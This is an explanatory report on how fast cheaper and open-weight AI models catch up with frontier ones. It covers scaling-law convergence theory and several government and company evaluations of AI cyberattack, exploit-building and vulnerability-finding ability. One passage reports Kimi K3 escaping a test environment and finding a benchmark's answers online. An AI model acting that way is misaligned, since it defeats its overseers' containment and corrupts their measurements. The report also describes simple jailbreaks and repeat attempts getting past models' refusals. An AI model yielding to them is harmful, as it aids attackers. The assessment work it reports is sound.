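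The model also assumes that each developer can use only what it trains itself. In practice, when a company publishes an AI model's parameters, everyone who can run it gets its abilities at once, so the university laboratory doesn't need to wait until it can afford to train one.

How long the large company's lead lasts depends on the task. Programs were already reading handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so extra compute can add almost nothing there and latecomers catch up. In lawsuits or high-speed trading, where the aim is to beat someone else, even a small lead can be very valuable.

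### Do small budgets converge with large ones?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with small, fixed budgets will eventually come close to the frontier. They start from a scaling law, a formula fitted to past training runs. It links training compute, C, to loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

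The loss never falls below 1.7, however much compute is used. Each doubling of compute removes about a tenth of the loss above that floor, so each doubling reduces the loss by less than the one before.

One developer spends $1,000 on every model, while the leading developer starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. The first developer's "effective compute", which counts both improvements, therefore grows 3.9-fold a year, and the leader's grows 14-fold. The gap in loss between their models peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By then, the leader would be spending over $100 trillion on a model, about as much as the whole world produces in a year.

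People who only want to run a model catch up faster. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of running a model of given quality falls 9-fold a year, the slowest rate in Epoch AI's earlier estimates, which ranged up to 900-fold. A tenfold fall in running costs lets a user run a model ten times as large, which under the scaling law would take about a hundred times as much compute to train. The available data only partly support the theory. Models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had been closing in on the best scores, but models with a fixed number of parameters had not.

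A later paper, whose authors include Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, shows that the conclusion depends on how one measures performance. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, write P(C) for the performance of a model with effective compute C. They call P a "normal" metric if it changes smoothly and never falls as compute increases. Two developers start with the same compute, C₀. Each year, the fixed-budget developer's effective compute multiplies by a and the leader's by a larger number, b. A normal metric is "meek" if the gap between them always disappears in the long run, whatever the values of C₀ > 0 and b > a > 1:

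P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

A normal metric that isn't meek is "mighty". On a mighty metric, the gap may keep growing or may settle at a constant size.

A normal metric with an upper bound is meek, because both developers' scores rise towards the same limit. The leader gets close to it first and then has little room left to improve, so the other developer narrows the gap.

**Unbounded metrics.** Suppose that a normal metric has no upper bound and that its rate of change with respect to log log C eventually moves in only one direction. It is then meek if, and only if, it grows more slowly than log log C:

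P(C) / log log C → 0 as C → ∞

The function log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, grows extremely slowly. Raising compute a million-fold, from 10^20 to 10^26 operations, adds only 0.26 to it. The leader's advantage disappears on metrics that grow more slowly than log log C and increases on metrics that grow faster. After t years, the logarithms of the leader's and follower's compute are t log b + log C₀ and t log a + log C₀, so their ratio approaches log b / log a. Taking the logarithm again turns this ratio into a difference, which approaches the constant log(log b / log a). On a metric that grows like log log C, the leader's advantage therefore settles at a fixed size.

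Few commonly used unbounded measures grow that slowly, so in practice the main question is whether a measure has a ceiling. The Epoch Capabilities Index has no ceiling and rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so a developer with a fixed budget should fall further behind on it every year. Fogelson and colleagues also prove that a metric is meek under exponential growth exactly when it is meek under the slower growth of a power law, so the results don't require compute to keep growing exponentially.

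### The same two developers on two scales

The same models can be described by percent correct, which has a ceiling, or by the length of task they can complete, which does not. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with annual growth factors of 1.36 for chips, 2.8 for algorithms and 3.0 for the leader's spending. Effective compute then grows 3.8-fold a year for a developer with a fixed budget and 11.4-fold for the leader. The fixed-budget developer therefore needs a year to match the growth that the leader achieves in about 0.55 years (log 3.8 / log 11.4).

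Suppose that both start with a model whose time horizon, at 50% success, is one hour. The leader's horizon doubles every 7 months, the trend that METR measured, and the other developer's doubles every 12.7 months. METR also found that models complete tasks a fifth as long as their time horizon about 80% of the time. A curve that fits this is:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (task length / time horizon)^0.86)

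The table applies these formulas to a fixed set of four-hour tasks.

| Year | Leader: percent correct | Fixed budget: percent correct | Gap | Leader: time horizon | Fixed budget: time horizon | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 23% | 0 points | 1 hour | 1 hour | 0 hours |
| 3 | 87% | 62% | 25 points | 35 hours | 7 hours | 28 hours |
| 6 | 99% | 90% | 9 points | 1,250 hours | 50 hours | 1,200 hours |
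| 10 | 99.99% | 99% | 1 point | 144,700 hours | 680 hours | 144,000 hours |

The fixed-budget developer falls well behind for a few years and then almost catches up when measured by percent correct, but the gap becomes very large when measured by time horizon. These numbers are an illustration. That METR's trend will continue for ten years is not a reliable assumption, since 144,700 hours is about 70 years of full-time work.

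The two scales diverge because small differences in reliability compound over a long task. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps has an even chance of completing 69 steps without one, while a model that makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps has the same chance of completing 693. The two models would score 99% and 99.9% on a test of single steps, so they would look almost equal even though the second can handle tasks ten times as long.

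### Which abilities spread

When a harm requires a fixed level of ability, cheaper models eventually reach that level. If some crime becomes practical once a model completes four-hour tasks 62% of the time, the leader in the example reaches that point after 20 months and the fixed-budget developer after three years. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that automating a phishing campaign or guiding a novice through key steps in making a weapon may be harms of this kind. For such harms, improvement beyond the required level adds much less danger than reaching it did.

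Cheaper models can take a long time to catch up if the required level is high. For 400-hour tasks, the leader would succeed 73% of the time after six years and the fixed-budget developer only 14%. After ten years, the figures would be 99% and 61%. Percent correct still converges, as the theorem implies, but until then the situation is much the same as if only frontier models were dangerous.

An advantage that depends on being ahead doesn't spread in the same way. A budget smartphone can now beat any human at chess, just as the strongest computer can, but it would lose to that computer. Researchers have found that in several board games, a program's strength grows as a power of its compute. If such a game has no draws and a player's chance of winning equals its share of the two players' combined strength, a leader whose compute grows faster than a fixed-budget rival's eventually wins nearly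 every game between them, even though both beat every human.

The same thing can happen when defenders use the best models. Suppose they keep making an attack harder, so its length always equals the leader's time horizon. The leader's success rate stays at 50%, while the fixed-budget developer's falls to 20% after three years and 6% after six. The theorem doesn't apply because the task keeps changing, even though percent correct still has a ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues mention that there may also be no fixed level at which more ability stops helping with the speed of an attack, the number of targets or the ability to adapt to active defenders.

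### How well the assumptions hold

The leaders' spending has so far grown about as fast as the theory assumes. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These totals presumably include serving customers as well as training. Spending can keep growing this fast only if revenue keeps up. Most progress at the frontier has come from compute, so if spending growth slows, the frontier will probably slow too, and cheaper models will catch up sooner.

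The assumption that everyone benefits equally from better methods is more doubtful. Mertens and colleagues found that companies' own techniques contributed about as much as shared ones to making small models efficient. Microsoft used its compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, while DeepSeek, one of the best-known makers of open-weight models, used its compute only 2.3 times as efficiently as they did. Some of the difference may not come from secret techniques, because efficiency also varied 41-fold between models from the same company.

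Cheaper models' scores will still converge with the leader's on a bounded measure as long as some progress continues to spread, but this could take much longer. If the fixed-budget developer in the worked example gained only 1.5-fold a year from better algorithms while the leader still gained 2.8-fold, the fixed-budget developer would score 86% on four-hour tasks after ten years instead of 99%. Fogelson and colleagues also note that many algorithmic improvements help large models more than small ones, which has the same effect as faster growth in the leader's spending.

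The original argument about loss assumes that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text, so it is weaker for newer kinds of training. Developers now also train models by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, and on text written by other models. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether their model applies to these methods. The later theorems don't depend on text prediction, but they require performance to follow a stable curve as effective compute grows. A new training method that only the leading developers have could break that pattern for a while.

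The best cheaper models have probably stayed close to the frontier because developers such as Moonshot AI have increased their spending and learned from stronger models, as well as benefiting from better chips and algorithms. If their budgets were fixed, the lag would grow by about five and a half months every year, on any measure, but Epoch AI's estimates for open-weight models have moved only from three months to four. Moonshot could not have trained a 2.8-trillion-parameter model for $1,000 or, without large gains in efficiency, for what a leading model cost in 2023. If these developers stopped spending more, or if distillation became harder, cheaper models would still reach today's frontier, but it would take longer.

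## How well do cheaper models carry out cyberattacks?

The best open-weight models can take over a small simulated company network without human help, though only in a minority of attempts. On most hacking tests, they do about as well as the best closed models did four to seven months earlier. One of these open-weight models built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Nearly all this evidence comes from large open-weight models. The security company AISLE has tested much smaller models on finding software flaws, which is only one part of an attack.

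### Seventy short tasks and one long one

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body within the British government's science department. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed models. The first test had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

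GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the leading models of four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

The long task was a cyber range, a simulated network built with deliberate weaknesses that let an attacker move through it step by step. The Last Ones, the range used here, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months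 older and had never been a leading model for hacking. AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

AISI gives the range less weight than the short tasks because it has few ranges and many tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it loses track of a long plan. A better scaffold would probably help more in the second case.

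The open-weight models were cheaper to run. At the developers' list prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore buy about 70 runs of V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs wouldn't help if V4-Pro stops because it lacks a necessary skill.

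### The American assessments

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, found a similar lag for GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines several hacking benchmarks into one score, much as the ECI does for general ability, and rates GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. In general ability, it rates the model level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. So GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in other work.

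One of these benchmarks, ExploitBench, tests whether a model can build an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. A model earns partial credit for milestones that range from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available credit, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview. The three closed models ranked differently on a set of "capture the flag" puzzles, a standard hacking exercise, where GPT-5.5 scored 70%, Mythos Preview 66%, Opus 4.8 48% and GLM-5.2 39%.

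Two weeks later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Moonshot AI's new model "significantly below" the leading closed ones. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 scored 24% this time, which shows that a change of set-up can move a score by a few points. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

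Partial credit makes K3 look closer to the leading models than it was. The leading models ran code of their choice on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 didn't do so on any of them. On this evidence, K3 wasn't good enough for an attacker who needed full control of V8.

K3 looked more dangerous on the simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the whole attack in 1 of 10 runs. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.5 then did so in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). K3's full success, the first by an open-weight model, came about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By then, the best closed models were succeeding in 6 or 7 of 10 runs.

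UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access to the network.

### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

K3's weakness at building exploits may have come from how Moonshot trained it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced attack requests, so a developer who distils Claude's answers would collect few examples of this skill. The government testers ran the American models with the filters off, so they measured an ability that competitors could hardly observe, let alone copy.

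If that explanation is right, the obstacle didn't last long. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August after training it on hacking tasks. In Z.ai's own tests on ExploitBench, only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Outside tests support the claim that GLM-5.3 was a large improvement. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete exploits by itself. They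 work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they also cite a September assessment by CAISI, which ranked GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

*Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 as close to the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, four months before GLM-5.3 came out. Epoch AI found a longer lag using its Cyber ECI, a version of its index that measures hacking ability. GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had been 6 to 7 months earlier, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch's lag is longer for hacking than for general ability, whereas CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2.

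Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares it with Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, using new cyber ranges with stronger defences. *Open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first range, Doing Life, as a small company network that follows baseline security guidance. Every machine runs real-time antivirus software, weaker login methods are disabled, and the machines sign their network traffic to prevent tampering.

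K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack on Doing Life in 3 of 10 runs and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Ten runs are too few to show which model is better. The results are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65% for K3.1 Pro and about 3% to 56% for Mythos 5. But the two models performed comparably on all three new ranges AISI used for the comparison, which is better evidence than the count on any one range. Neither model completed Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range.

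Faisal puts the cost at about $42 per successful run. If that excludes failed runs, and those cost about the same, an attacker with a 30% success rate would spend an average of $140 per success. Either amount is tiny compared with a human expert's wages.

AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July while the level of hacking ability available to everyone has risen. In July, it warned that its estimate couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made that spring. K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5 on these ranges.

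### Why the estimates differ

The table shows the estimated lags. For K3.1 Pro, the shorter lag is measured to the model's release in October and the longer one to the release of its weights.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
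| AISI, 32-step attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| AISI, 32-step attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None (below Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |
| CAISI, combined cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Barry, Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | The closed frontier of early 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, three defended ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 4–5 months |

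**Length of task.** In the July tests, both open-weight models were further behind on the long attack than on the short tasks. One likely reason is that small differences in reliability compound over 32 steps. If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the attack, a model that completed 10% of its runs would succeed at 93.1% of steps, and a model that completed 70% would succeed at 98.9%. This is a rough illustration, because real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry after failing.

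Length can't be the whole explanation, though. K3.1 Pro was only four to five months behind on whole attacks, while K3 was far behind on ExploitBench, which tests one part of an attack. A model's strengths and weaknesses also depend on which skills its developers chose to train.

**Choice of closed model.** The table gives lags, whereas the assessment of K3 reported its gap to the best models of the time, which sounds much worse. Both can be true of the same model. K3 earned less than half as much credit on ExploitBench as the American leaders, but its 32% was not far below the 38% that CAISI had recorded for Opus 4.8 earlier in the month. (The set-ups may have differed slightly.)

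The December comparison could mislead in the opposite direction, because Mythos 5 was the frontier model in June. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest range the institute had built, apparently the same one that K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 had both failed to beat. So in December the newest closed models could do something that no open-weight model had yet done.

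AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so its July figures probably overstate the lag slightly. The testers also switched off the filters around the closed models. This is the right way to compare ability, but criminals can't normally get a developer to do it for them. An open-weight model may therefore help an attacker more than the closed models available to the public would, even when it is less capable.

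### What the simulations leave out

The Last Ones has no defenders who watch the network and respond, and attackers aren't penalized for setting off alarms. Its designers made sure that a route through the network exists. The attack also starts after the intruder has gained a foothold, so it doesn't test whether the model could get in from outside. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-run bank.

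The lack of defenders in the simulations affects open-weight and closed models alike, so it exaggerates the danger of both more than it distorts the lag between them. But it could make the lag look somewhat shorter than it is. An attacker in a simulation can fail nine times and succeed on the tenth, while on a real network any of those failures might alert the owner. Reliability therefore matters more on real networks, and in July the closed models were much more reliable than K3. The newer ranges partly address this problem because they include defences. K3.1 Pro got past antivirus software and signed traffic in some runs, about as often as Mythos 5.

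A model can also do well on a test by cheating. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 escaped from a test environment in August and found a benchmark's answers online. Faisal notes that AISI cut both models off from the internet for the December tests.

There are few controlled results from real networks. Axios reported in August that researchers at the security firm Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This shows that attackers use freely available tools, but not how much the model contributed, since an open-source agent can run on a closed model.

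### Trained refusals did little to stop the tests

The open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused most of the thirty clearly malicious requests CAISI gave it, even when the testers added publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. But it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks CAISI gave it from ExploitBench.

The difference probably comes from how the requests look. A security engineer testing a company's defences does much of the same work as a criminal, so a model that refuses only when the user announces a crime will miss most of the requests that matter. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a similar result from the nonprofit SaferAI, whose tests found that GLM-5.2 refused no offensive cyber tasks. K3.1 Pro refused nothing in December. V4-Pro refused a few of the British institute's short tasks, but a small number of repeat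 attempts got past the refusals.

Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic chose the techniques and knew its own defences, so the comparison may somewhat overstate Claude's advantage. These results are for GLM-5.3 as Z.ai released it, before anyone has trained away its refusals.

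### From a Firefox fix to an attack

When a software company fixes a flaw, the fix often appears in public code before users receive the update. During this "patch gap", an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix and target people who still have the old version. Until recently, this took a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), a study from Epoch AI, tested whether GLM-5.3 could use public security fixes to attack Firefox, which has about 200 million users. In a simulated environment, the model had up to 48 hours to find an attack on each version, using only information that was public when that version came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each attack would have let an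 attacker read a file on a person's computer once that person opened a web page. An attacker could use the same access to steal saved passwords.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computation, excluding the work needed to get the attacks working. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early trials and building a realistic test environment. Spread over six versions, that is more than $16,000 each. A criminal group starting from nothing would have to do some of the same preparation, though it could reuse the results for every later version, as Epoch did.

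An attacker would still need several things that the experiment supplied or left out:

- **A second flaw.** The attacks on the most recent versions combined the publicly corrected flaw with another that nobody had published. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October. A new attack of this kind would probably need a replacement.
- **Speed.** Mozilla now ships updates every week. An attack that takes two days to build leaves only a few days in which to use it, and fewer against people who update promptly.
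- **Victims.** Someone has to bring people to the harmful page, and then make use of whatever the attack collects.

A competent criminal group could manage all of this, but a beginner with $1,000 would find it difficult. The model did the part of the work that used to require the rarest skills.

Ament and colleagues spent about $100,000 more on similar attacks against Google Chrome, and all failed. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet available.

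Anthropic had run a comparable experiment with Mythos Preview, which built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes. These figures don't show which model is better, because Anthropic counted individual fixes and required the exploit to run code of the attacker's choice, while Epoch counted versions of the browser and required only that the attack read a file. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, but by October anyone could use GLM-5.3.

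Epoch used GLM-5.3 through commercial providers, including Z.ai itself. These companies can filter requests, but none of their safeguards interrupted the work. Although the researchers had described it as a security exercise, they say a real attacker's activity would otherwise have looked the same.

### Removing the hacking material

Before releasing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the open release would not extend what freely available models could do. Unlike refusal training, this aims to limit the model's ability to help attackers, and a user can't restore a missing skill just by removing refusals.

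Moonshot compared the released model with a version it trained without the cuts. Constantin reports that on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the uncut version solved 90.5% of tasks, the released version 81%, and the older K3 33.3%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the uncut version's improvement over K3.

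One likely reason is that hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more trial-and-error training across hundreds of kinds of work. A model that learns to find and fix bugs in large programs also learns much of what it needs to exploit them. Developers can't remove this knowledge by deleting examples of attacks from the training data, and removing it by other means would ruin the model's ability to program.

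Britain's AISI independently tested K3.1 Pro in December, using the model as Moonshot had released it, and found that it still matched Mythos 5. Anyone with the weights could also try to train the model on the missing material, though this takes more skill and computation than removing refusals.

The cuts also affected only one company's model. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, higher than the released K3.1 Pro, so an attacker could avoid Moonshot's restrictions by downloading DeepSeek's model.

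## Did small models match Claude Mythos at finding security flaws?

Small models recognised one of the best-known flaws Claude Mythos Preview had found, but only after researchers showed them the flawed code. Most also reported a flaw in the repaired version. One of OpenAI's cheapest models, run with a simple scaffold, later found new bugs in the core of an operating system for under $100. Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was turning flaws into working attacks.

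### What Anthropic announced

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Two became central to the dispute. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a computer remotely. A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system, could give an attacker complete control of a file server.

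*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mythos Preview first ranked a program's files by how likely they were to contain bugs. Separate copies then took one file each, with little instruction beyond a request to find a security flaw. Each copy could run the program to check for suspected flaws, and a final copy judged whether each report was real and important. About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD found the 27-year-old flaw and produced several dozen other findings, for under $20,000 in total. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

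Anthropic's restrictions on access to Claude Mythos would achieve much less if cheap models that anyone can use could already do the same work.

### Eight models and two flaws

Stanislav Fort, chief scientist of the security company AISLE, argued in reply to Anthropic that the system around a model matters more than the model. AISLE profits if customers believe this, because it sells an automated system that finds and repairs flaws using models from several developers.

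In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight models the function (a short, named section of a program) that contained each flaw. Most were small, though DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are large open-weight models. Each model answered a single question without tools. All eight identified the FreeBSD flaw and rated it as serious. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses 3.6 billion parameters for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

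The FreeBSD flaw is a common type in which a program copies data without checking that it fits. The OpenBSD flaw is subtler and depends on how a computer compares very large numbers. Fort graded the models' answers on the OpenBSD flaw. GPT-OSS-120b got an A+ and suggested essentially the same repair that OpenBSD had made. Kimi K2 got an A−, and the other six ranged from B+ to F. The F went to Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD but called the OpenBSD code "robust to such scenarios".

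Fort calls this unevenness across tasks a "jagged frontier". In another test, over 25 models examined a short program that looked unsafe but wasn't. GPT-OSS-20b got it right, while GPT-OSS-120b and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got it wrong. Some of the changes in ranking may be due to chance, because Fort ran many of the models only once and some gave different answers when asked again. Fort first ran this test in May 2025, and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 passes it.

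### Showing the models where to look

Mythos Preview had to find the flaws in whole programs, whereas the models AISLE tested were given the function containing the flaw, often with a hint. The OpenBSD prompt told them to consider the behaviour that causes the flaw. Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve if they had to search for the flaws themselves.

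*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by the code-scanning software vendor Semgrep, measured how much it helps to show a model only the function that contains the flaw. Semgrep gave five models eight attempts at each flaw, first with the whole file and then with only the function. With the whole file, the models listed the right function first in 1 of 40 attempts on OpenBSD and 2 of 40 on FreeBSD. They did much better with only the function. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw every time when given the whole file, but gave at least two of the three parts of the explanation every time when given only the function.

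The five models included Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were among the best publicly available at the time. Semgrep's result therefore shows that searching is hard, but not that small models are worse at it than large ones. Semgrep also couldn't test Mythos Preview under the same conditions.

A better scaffold can provide some of the missing help. The security firm Vidoc ran Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 inside a freely available coding agent. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, but GPT-5.4 never did. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports a cost of under $30 a file. Both models also found the FreeBSD flaw, but they only partly reproduced two others from Anthropic's list.

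### Repaired code and false alarms

After Fort published the first results, Chase Brower pointed out on X that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a flaw when given the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort then ran six of the models three times on each version. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code.

In Fort's rerun, the models flagged 100% of the flawed code (their *sensitivity*) but passed 33% of the sound code (their *specificity*). High sensitivity means little by itself, since a program that flags everything would also score 100%. GPT-OSS-120b was the only model to get every run right.

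Low specificity is a serious problem in a large scan because most code is sound. Suppose a program has 100,000 functions, 100 of which contain a serious flaw. The table shows what three hypothetical scanners would report.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Real flaws reported | False alarms | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | One-third | 100 | 66,600 | 1 in 667 |
| 80% | 99% | 80 | 999 | 1 in 13 |
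| 80% | 99.9% | 80 | 100 | 4 in 9 |

If an expert needs ten minutes to check each report, checking all the first scanner's reports would take more than five years of full-time work. The second scanner misses a fifth of the flaws, but the expert could check all its reports in under five weeks.

Fort's figure of one-third probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary code, because a repaired function looks almost the same as the flawed one and the prompts encouraged the models to look for flaws. But asking the same model again may not help. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 were wrong about the repaired code in every run.

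### Scanning a whole operating system

A week later, AISLE tried the search without showing the models where to look. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a scanner called nano-analyzer that examines each file in a program separately. A cheap model writes a briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters it. The model then uses the briefing to look for flaws, and reviews each finding in several sceptical rounds. During the review it can search the rest of the code, but it can't run the program.

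Fort first tested six models with this scanner on the full 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw. The models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and correctly reported nothing about it in 17 of 18 runs on the repaired file. GPT-OSS-20b had previously failed every run on the repaired code and now passed them all, but it also now missed the real flaw in one of three runs. The scanner reduced sensitivity somewhat but greatly improved specificity. These counts appear to cover only this flaw and exclude any false alarms elsewhere in the file.

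Fort then used GPT-5.4 nano to scan the kernel, or core, of the FreeBSD operating system. The kernel has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. The scan took ten hours, and hundreds of findings remained after the model reviewed its own results. Fort used stronger coding assistants to examine the 30 to 40 findings with the highest confidence scores. Model use for this scan, another of OpenBSD and all the tests cost under $100, not including people's time.

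Some of the findings were real, but the confirmed ones were modest. Fort lists two bugs in FreeBSD's file-sharing code as confirmed. Macklem (2026), who maintains that code, accepted the fix for one in *Re*, a reply on a public FreeBSD mailing list, but doubted that the bug had caused a serious problem. Macklem planned to look at the other later and thought it unlikely to cause serious trouble. A conventional scanning tool had already found the first bug in another copy of the code in 2017.

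A third finding, an apparently 26-year-old memory error in networking code, may matter more. FreeBSD's security team was still investigating how serious it was when Fort published the results.

The scanner reliably found only a handful of 15 flaws that AISLE had previously discovered in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and Fort doesn't report that it found the OpenBSD flaw. For *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar reran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. The rerun found the known flaw, though not on the first attempt, and reported it among many false alarms.

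AISLE's full commercial system did better. Fort notes in *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* that FreeBSD credited AISLE with three of its eight security advisories in April. It credited Anthropic with two of them, plus the original file-server flaw in late March. This is good evidence that a strong system can compete with Mythos Preview at finding flaws, but weak evidence about small models, because Fort doesn't say which models the system used.

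### Which stages needed a strong model

Fort divides the work into stages and argues that Anthropic's announcement made them look like a single ability. Model strength mattered much more at some stages than at others.

| Stage | What cheaper models did | Did a stronger model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Search: choosing where to look | GPT-5.4 nano read every file in the FreeBSD kernel | Less, if a cheap model can read everything |
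| Detection: recognising a flaw | All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw; two did well on OpenBSD | For subtle flaws, but not consistently |
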